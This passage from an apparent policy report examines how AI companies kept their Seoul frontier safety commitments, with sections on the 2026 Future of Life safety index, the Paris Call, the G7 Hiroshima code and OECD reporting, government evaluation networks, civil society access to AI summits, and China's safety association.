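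Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the original 16 signers, concluded in February 2025 that most of them had not met every component. It named Mistral, as well as Meta and xAI, even though the latter two had published frameworks.

METR's December 2025 comparison records which elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. Nine set out conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set out conditions for halting its development. Only six did both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's did neither, and dealt mainly with problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs. By this measure, fewer than a third of the 20 signers had put the central Seoul promise, not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, into a published policy.

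France, which hosted the next summit, did little to press the companies. It renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks in time for Paris. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that the frameworks were discussed at events that participating organisations had hastily arranged in hotels around the city. Governments therefore did not ask each company for its framework in public at the one meeting where they could have.

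### The Chinese signers since 2025

AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described compliance with the Seoul commitments as "patchy" worldwide and said that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled them. METR's December 2025 list still included no Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Zhipu had not published a framework by 3 June 2026, more than two years after signing.

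A wider count suggests that Chinese developers publish little about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis matched a published safety result to 31 of them, and in nine cases the result was available at or before launch. Zhipu and MiniMax were among the nine companies.

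This is weaker evidence about the Seoul commitments than it may appear, because the period begins three years before the summit and the count covers all the companies' releases, whereas the commitments apply only to frontier models. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, but private tests are not enough to meet the third Seoul outcome, which was about publishing.

There is some evidence about the models themselves, although it comes from a competitor. Anthropic tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and reported that its safeguards were weak (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

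DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, published the most detailed recent Chinese policy on 3 December 2026, setting out its rules for managing systemic risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sort unreleased models into three risk tiers. The policy looks much like a Seoul safety framework. Evidently, a Chinese company did not have to sign the Seoul commitments to produce such a framework, and signing did not ensure that it would.

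### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the fullest recent attempt to check how AI companies behave. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the final score is the average of their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

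| Company | Home country | Seoul signer | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States (Google) | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | United States | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Yes | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | Yes | D | F |
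| DeepSeek | China | No | F | F |
| Mistral | France | Yes | F | F |

The three companies that failed came from the United States, China and Europe, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". Two of them, xAI and Mistral, had signed the Seoul commitments. The four highest-scoring companies had also signed, but so had most of the companies in the table. Below the top four, signatories did not consistently score higher than non-signatories. Zhipu, which signed, scored 0.88 on a scale where a C is worth 2.0, while Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 without signing.

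OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek received lower overall grades than in the previous edition, from winter 2025, and only Meta's grade improved.

The Seoul commitments are only one of the 37 indicators behind these grades, so the grades are not a direct measure of compliance with them. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and a company could reasonably decline either. The panel relied heavily on what companies disclosed. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so their low scores may partly reflect missing information rather than bad practice. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

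The institute says that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment, and it criticises Zhipu for deferring entirely to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity". Under the state-centred model, a company that waits for the government's rules and follows them is doing what it should, but such a company will tend to score lower on an index built around company frameworks. The criticism of Zhipu is still fair, because the company had promised in Seoul to write its own framework.

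### The retreat from the promise to stop

The institute's most serious finding is that even the best companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had by mid-2026 "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do, which the index's reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

Meta retreated from an earlier commitment. The framework that METR quoted in December 2025 said that Meta would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be reduced. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse a similar retreat in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment.

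Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three make their support conditional on several leading companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. The companies have a serious argument for these conditions, because a developer that stopped alone would lose money and influence while a rival built the dangerous model, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

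In Seoul, each company promised to stop if its own model was too dangerous, with no condition about what its rivals were doing. It is harder to say whether the newer conditions break that promise, because the clause that allows approaches to evolve covers all eight paragraphs of the text, including the one about stopping. A company that explains its reasons in public can argue that it has complied with the text's wording. If that argument holds, companies can withdraw the most important promise in the text by announcing the withdrawal.

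A pause that depends on rivals in other countries would also need someone to decide when it begins and ends and to check that everyone has stopped, which the Seoul commitments do not provide for. The institute notes that the companies' proposals leave these points undefined. Companies could try to settle them by contract, but inspecting developers in both the United States and China would almost certainly require the consent of both governments. On pausing, the leading signers have moved from a promise each could keep alone towards an arrangement that resembles a treaty.

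### Broken pledges and the case for making them

The Seoul text names no body to review the companies' frameworks and provides no penalty for broken promises, no complaints procedure and no way to remove a signer. METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute have taken on the checking, but none of them can demand documents or inspect a model without the company's consent. They can damage a company's reputation, but public criticism has had little visible effect on Mistral. Critics named the company in February 2025, and the Future of Life Institute was still asking it to publish a full framework in the summer of 2026.

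The Midas Project objects that a company's reputation improves on the day it signs, whether or not it later keeps its promises. The British government gave critics some reason to worry about this. When Computer Weekly asked whether the voluntary promises were enough and when ministers would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

Defenders of the pledges first point to their speed. The Seoul commitments came six months after the first summit, at Bletchley Park, and nine months later twelve companies had published frameworks. A treaty would probably still have been under negotiation. The pledges also included a Chinese company, which a treaty could not have done, since China's government did not join the leaders' declaration at the same summit.

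The second argument is that pledges help prepare for later laws. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments on this basis. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" but were an important step towards an international system.

Later events partly support him. METR compares the company frameworks with two newer texts. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, and a California law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Both rely on risk thresholds, as the Seoul commitments do. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. By 2026, the law was probably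 a stronger reason than the original pledge for companies to keep their frameworks up to date.

Legislators who build on company frameworks start from a design in which each developer sets its own thresholds, and they may find that design hard to replace later. Governments had planned to reduce this discretion. Freshfields reported that in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Shared thresholds would have let outsiders hold every company to the same limit.

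### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, governments and companies made a new set of promises at a meeting in Paris hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Unlike in Seoul, governments and companies signed the same document. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four civil society and research organisations, including LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation. Of the companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already signed the Seoul commitments, while Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI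 and Synthesia had not.

The declaration remained open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, without Sakana AI, and no civil society groups. Unlike the Canadian version, the French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results.

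The signers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, set up a public repository for them, and share information about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets companies that already work with outside testers continue as before and puts little pressure on others to start.

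Developers that sign the Paris Call promise to install mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, including during training and internal use. The Seoul commitments contained no such promise, but they tied the duty to stop to a threshold, whereas the Paris Call does not specify when a company must use its shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, so the thresholds that ministers had hoped to agree by February 2025 were still missing 21 months later. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth.

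The Paris Call gives governments a larger role than the Seoul pledge did. Signers commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. In Seoul, governments could advise a company on its thresholds if the company thought this appropriate. The Paris wording is closer to ordinary regulation, but it adds nothing to the duties of a company whose home government has no such standards.

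The declaration does not require signers to have kept their earlier promises. Its opening credits the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork for cooperation. Mistral signed the declaration five months after the Future of Life Institute's evidence showed that the company had still not delivered the full framework it promised in the previous round.

The coalition also includes fewer of the largest developers. Fifteen of the 20 companies that accepted the Seoul commitments, including Google and Meta, were missing from the first Paris list. The United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are on neither the Canadian nor the Dutch list.

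## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its voluntary reports

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chose how to tell the public what it had done. The G7, a group of seven large democracies with advanced economies, tried to get companies to answer the same questions. Its leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, almost seven months before the Seoul summit. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 leaders had started in Japan that May.

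According to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), the G7 governments drafted the code with input from companies, academics, civil society and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Companies choose whether to report on how they follow the code. The OECD publishes their reports on its website, with a notice that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what they contain.

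### The eleven actions

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, governments addressed the developers of "the most advanced AI systems". In plain words, they asked these organisations to:

1. test systems for risks before and after release, partly through independent outsiders, and reduce the risks they find;
2. watch for weaknesses and misuse once a system is in use;
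3. publish what each significant new system can and cannot do, along with test results;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and publish policies for managing risk, including privacy policies;
6. protect model weights and other secrets from hackers and from their own staff;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible;
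8. give priority to research on safety and to measures that reduce risk;
9. build systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to write international technical standards, and use them;
11. manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code covers much more than the severe risks at the centre of the Seoul commitments. Under the first action alone, the G7 lists biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. The code is also less exact, since companies do not have to set a threshold at which they would stop. The nearest equivalent is a sentence against developing or deploying systems in ways that undermine democratic values or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but the G7 did not define "substantial".

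The G7 governments presented the code as a stopgap, asking organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They also promised to propose ways of monitoring it, and the first monitoring tool appeared 15 months later.

### From a question to a published answer

Italy, which chaired the G7 in 2024, had the group's digital officials ask the OECD for a way to monitor the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that these officials oversaw a draft questionnaire, with advice from businesses, academics and civil society in G7 countries. Twenty organisations from ten countries then tested it between July and September. They included developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that sell AI auditing. The ten countries, all wealthy, were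 five G7 members plus Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland.

The OECD opened the finished questionnaire on 7 February 2025. It has seven sections, most of which cover several of the code's actions.

Anthropic's answer on the sixth action, security, shows how the process works. The G7 had asked developers to run a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal model weights or other secrets. The OECD made this the last part of a five-part question in its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. The other four parts cover how an organisation assesses cybersecurity risks, limits access to its model weights and manages vulnerabilities, and how often it reviews its security.

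Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all five parts in one sentence, which refers readers to two sections of the company's website. The report went online on 15 April 2025, the deadline for the first round. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not judge whether an answer like Anthropic's is adequate.

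A reader who wants to know whether Anthropic has an insider threat programme must therefore look on the company's website, which Anthropic can rewrite at any time and has since updated. Most of Anthropic's answers refer to the part of the site called *Voluntary Commitments*, which now discusses compliance with SB 53, the Californian law on safety frameworks that took effect in January 2026. The report is still dated 2025, but its links lead to newer text. Anthropic did answer some questions directly, such as how it tells users that they are dealing with an AI system and how it trains staff on its safety policy.

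The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting in ways that contradict its report. But it would probably have to learn about the problem from a journalist, a researcher or a whistleblower.

### The first round

Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published that September, analyses the first 20 reports.

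Large technology firms described more advanced methods than small ones, particularly for risks to society as a whole. Smaller organisations concentrated on risks in their own sectors. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of 19 reports, notes that several participants used AI tools to test other AI systems. It also reports that companies selling to consumers often published detailed documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses tended to give such information privately to clients. Disclosure of training data was inconsistent, and few firms beyond the largest had adopted watermarks or similar tools.

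When it announced the analysis, OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports cannot establish this because they contain only what companies chose to write about themselves. The analysis is better evidence of gaps in companies' practices, since companies have little reason to understate what they do.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is more critical. It draws on 24 reports, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews with some of the people who designed or used the questionnaire. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all submitted reports, are donors to Brookings. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Thirteen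 organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. These differences make it hard to compare two companies on the same question, although allowing such comparisons was a main purpose of the questionnaire.

Most answers were also "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described tests without giving error rates or other results, and often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" They also noticed that developers under intense public scrutiny, which had the most capacity to answer fully, sometimes gave less detail and pointed to documents they had already published.

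Companies may not want their reports compared more closely. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but participants objected, according to Bogen and colleagues. A company whose report was rated weaker than its rivals' would lose the reputational benefit of volunteering.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. OECD (2026) lists the main changes. The format is simpler and more structured. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) can each focus on the questions relevant to them. Organisations can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of writing their own descriptions. The new version also covers AI agents.

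Participants in the first round had asked for several of these changes, including drop-down menus and separate modules for different roles. The OECD also wanted to extend the framework "beyond large model developers", according to its press release, and to attract small and medium-sized firms in particular. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft contributed to the informal task force behind version 2.0, so one of the companies that answers the questions also helped write them.

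Bogen and colleagues had recommended that the reports show whether an outside auditor had examined any part of them, and what the auditor found. This would have made the reports more reliable, but the OECD's list of updates does not include it.

### Who reported in 2026

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public table contained 35 reports for that year:

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
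|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France accounts for all of the net growth. It chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, which suggests that a host government can recruit companies when it tries. Two other G7 members, Italy and the United Kingdom, had no reports in either year.

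Developers based in China are not eligible to report, so we can infer little from their absence about their willingness to do so. Bogen and colleagues explain that an organisation must come from a member of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group now run with the OECD, or from a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these categories.

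Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round reported again. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not by the end of November, although the OECD expects a report at least every 12 months. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them appeared in the table six months later. Mistral, which had also missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, was among those that had not yet reported.

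The table does not give the organisations' sizes, so this grouping, based on their names, is rough. Five develop leading general-purpose models: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and an unnamed American organisation that is almost certainly Google, which reported the year before. Another 12 are large established companies, such as Fujitsu, Infosys, Salesforce and RATP, the Paris transport operator. Most of the remaining 18 are start-ups, consultancies and specialised firms, and one is Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

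Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues examined in the first round, 18 had at least 250 employees. The share of smaller organisations has therefore risen from a quarter to roughly half, though the two counts use different methods.

The total rose from 25 reports to 35, but the number from the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments was five in both 2025 and 2026, as Cohere joined and Amazon did not return. The higher total therefore does not necessarily mean that compliance is growing among the developers for whom the G7 wrote the code. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have never submitted a report.

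Many of the eleven actions also make little sense for a small firm that builds on another company's model, because it cannot explain how the developer secured the weights or chose the training data. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections of its 2025 report as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller firms mixed useful detail with promotion, which is unsurprising because the OECD displays each participant's name and logo.

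There is a reasonable case for including them. The G7 asked organisations to apply the actions to deploying and using AI as well as developing it, and a well-tested model can still do harm if a hospital or an employer uses it badly. Small firms may also learn more from answering the questions than a company that already has a large safety team. As more of them join, however, the framework serves more to spread good practice through the wider industry and less to monitor a few powerful developers. Separating the answers by role will help readers find the developers, but it will not increase the number of developers that report.

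### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan has widened support for the code through two groups. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support "the spirit" of the process, and a Partners' Community in February 2025 for companies, international organisations and civil society groups. Members of either group take on no binding duties.

*Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that the Friends Group had 66 members in March 2026, including the European Union, and the Partners' Community had 38. Thirty-four Friends Group members attended that month's meeting in Tokyo.

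China appears to belong to neither the Friends Group nor the Partners' Community. The full membership lists in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, cover 57 countries and the EU in the first group and 26 partners in the second. Neither list includes China or a Chinese company. The ministry's account of the March 2026 meeting doesn't mention China either, and it would very likely have mentioned such a prominent new member.

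The code's language about democratic values does not fully explain this, because Vietnam and Laos, both one-party communist states, are in the Friends Group. A more likely obstacle is that the G7, in which China has no seat, wrote the code and only then invited others to support it. Xi Jinping objected to that kind of rule-making in his 2015 speech.

Some other governments engage with both camps. Serbia and Brazil are founding signers of WAICO, but Serbia is also in the Friends Group and Brazil attended the Tokyo meeting as an observer.

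Companies in countries that support the code cannot always use the reporting framework. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not report, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, where two of the Seoul signers are based. The position of three EU members among the 13 was uncertain.

In Tokyo, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan of voluntary projects, many led by companies and non-profits alongside governments. Japan and Singapore are comparing the code with South-East Asia's own guide to AI governance. SaferAI, a European non-profit, offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. Fayston Preparatory School is helping lead a study of how the reporting framework fits with other rules. Several companies mostly list things they already do, such as publishing documents about their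 models. Companies and civil society groups have a real part in this work, but none of it involves deciding what a developer must do.

### Comparable disclosure or enforceable law

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit that trains AI policy specialists, belongs to the Partners' Community but has criticised the code. In a June 2025 statement reproduced in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, it welcomed the first reports as "a meaningful step" towards accountability. It also told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". CAIDP asked them to turn the principles into enforceable law, prohibit AI systems that violate human rights, and ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

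It argues that people harmed by an AI system need a right they can enforce. Someone who is wrongly refused a loan can't do much with a report in which the bank's software supplier describes its own ethics policy. If the supplier dislikes a question, it can give a vague answer or stop reporting.

Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued when the 2025 analysis came out that voluntary reports give companies common reference points, spread good practice and reduce differences between national rules. A shared questionnaire can also reach companies in countries that have no AI law, and could spare companies from describing the same practices differently to every regulator.

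These positions are compatible in principle, since the G7 expected regulation to follow the code. The evidence so far supports CAIDP's view of what reports can do alone. The OECD's argument depends on readers being able to compare reports, and in the first round they mostly could not. Version 2.0 may make comparison easier, but a better format will not let readers verify the answers.

Law also seems to influence what companies write in their voluntary reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that organisations emphasised EU legislation as a source for their AI governance. Anthropic separates the framework it uses to comply with the Californian law from its voluntary safety policy, which it says may go further than the law requires. For the largest developers, the Hiroshima reports may therefore be most useful as a common place to describe practices that other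 rules already require.

Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments in the Friends Group could give the reports more weight without legislation by favouring companies with good reports when buying AI systems or awarding funding. This would give companies a commercial reason to answer well, but officials would have to judge the answers, which the OECD avoids doing.

G7 leaders have shown little sign of taking up either idea. In December 2025 their digital ministers expressed interest in the framework's "continued uptake", but the texts the leaders issued at their June 2026 summit do not appear to mention the Hiroshima process.

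## Expert networks and civil society in each camp

G7 leaders were free to ignore the Center for AI and Digital Policy's call for enforceable law. Most researchers and campaigners in AI governance are in the same position. Governments invite them to advise, then decide how much of the advice to use. Scientists tend to be invited on better terms than campaigners.

### The International AI Safety Report

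At the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, which was first published in full in January 2025. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people drafted it. Specialists commented on early versions, and the team then sent a combined draft to an advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers used the comments "where appropriate".

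Governments take part through the advisory panel, whose members were nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. These nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the writing team had full discretion over the content, so a government could object to a finding through its nominee but could not remove it. The writers also make no policy recommendations, which probably helps governments accept this arrangement.

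The nominating countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities and research groups. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, were senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, was one of the writers.

The writers have some ties to governments and companies. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft. They included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which make some of the models it discusses, but no major Chinese developer. Another 30 organisations reviewed it as civil society, a label used loosely enough to include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

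### The network of government institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI and, in some countries, tests models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and names the UK as coordinator.

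The US institute in the network had already dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, says the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The members mostly compare testing methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 that coincided with the members' first guidance for independent evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make two tests comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep adequate records. It does not oblige any developer to submit a model for testing. Canada's institute has separately argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards.

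Industry leaders and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, but only government institutes belong to the network. Its structure is therefore closer to the multilateral model than to the multistakeholder model most of its members have traditionally supported.

China is not a member of the network. Meinhardt and Webster, in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, write that governments formalised it while it was still unclear whether China would take part in its meetings and joint tests. Chinese evaluators who want to change the guidance have to do so from outside the network.

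### Civil society at four summits

The organisers of the Bletchley summit deliberately kept it small. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, cited the size of the building and the wish to keep the meeting tightly focused. The UK government's official list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 46 organisations under academia and civil society, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 27 governments. Most of the 46 were universities and research institutes, and only a few, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, were mainly campaigners. The two from China were Concordia AI and the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

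The civil society groups at Bletchley joined roundtables with ministers and the heads of the largest AI companies. In a joint statement, the groups objected to the prominence of "a narrow section of the AI industry". Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, a commentary critical of the whole summit series, describes Bletchley as exclusive but also as the summit that came closest to concrete government commitments.

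The hosts of the Seoul summit promised places to "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024).

The Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants, according to Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). Before the summit, Data Privacy Brasil complained in *Global AI governance* of limited funding and "opaque selection processes", and asked the organisers to make public how they chose participants. France set up a steering committee and working groups with members from outside government, but Hickok, Mohan and colleagues found in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026) that these had "variable impact" and that outside groups had only restricted access to the main summit. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) likewise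 concluded that engaging directly with stakeholders would have been more constructive.

India opened the fourth summit to the public in February 2026 and recorded 600,000 participants. This figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because the event was closer to a trade fair. *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), by the founding director of an Indian digital rights group, analysed the summit's 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. Chief executives had their own roundtable, but there was no civil society plenary of similar standing.

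The organisers did not admit civil society on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. Alanoca and Okolo add that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) called civil society engagement on rights "woefully absent from the start". This seems too sweeping, because India accredited civil society sessions and put them on the main programme. Hickok and colleagues, who ran an accredited side event for more than 400 people, complain more precisely of a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but still largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions.

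Attendance grew several thousandfold between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, but access to decision-makers may have worsened. The few campaigners admitted to Bletchley could argue with ministers directly. Far more could speak in Delhi, but not on the day the leaders attended.

### Executives at the G7

AI executives did not have this difficulty at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. France invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Salesforce and several start-ups, and national leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with them over a working lunch. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call the invitation unprecedented.

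Executives also gained a more permanent place through the AI for Good Global Commission, which the head of the ITU, Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce launched on 2 July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, the leaders of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Leaders have a good reason to listen to these companies, which know things about their models that officials do not. Writing about Delhi, Gupta objects that such meetings give corporations parity with governments and let them negotiate the rules they will have to follow. The Évian lunch fits that description at least as well as anything in Delhi. However, the lunch shows that the executives had access to leaders, but not that they influenced them. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including a call for a safer digital space for minors, and Tanner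 and colleagues attribute none of the wording to the executives.

Which groups are consulted matters because their priorities differ. In consultations before the UN Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first.

### China's counterpart to a safety institute

China introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. The fullest study of it is by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, who drew on dozens of interviews. Eight institutions founded it:

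- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry.

The association's best-known figures already had influence in China and contacts abroad. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been the association's main public spokesperson.

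In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. The UK's institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's website was only in English, and its address and phone number belonged to Tsinghua. Some of its members test models, but the association did not. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. The design also helped at home, because the government did not have to choose between the several groups that had been competing to become China's safety institute.

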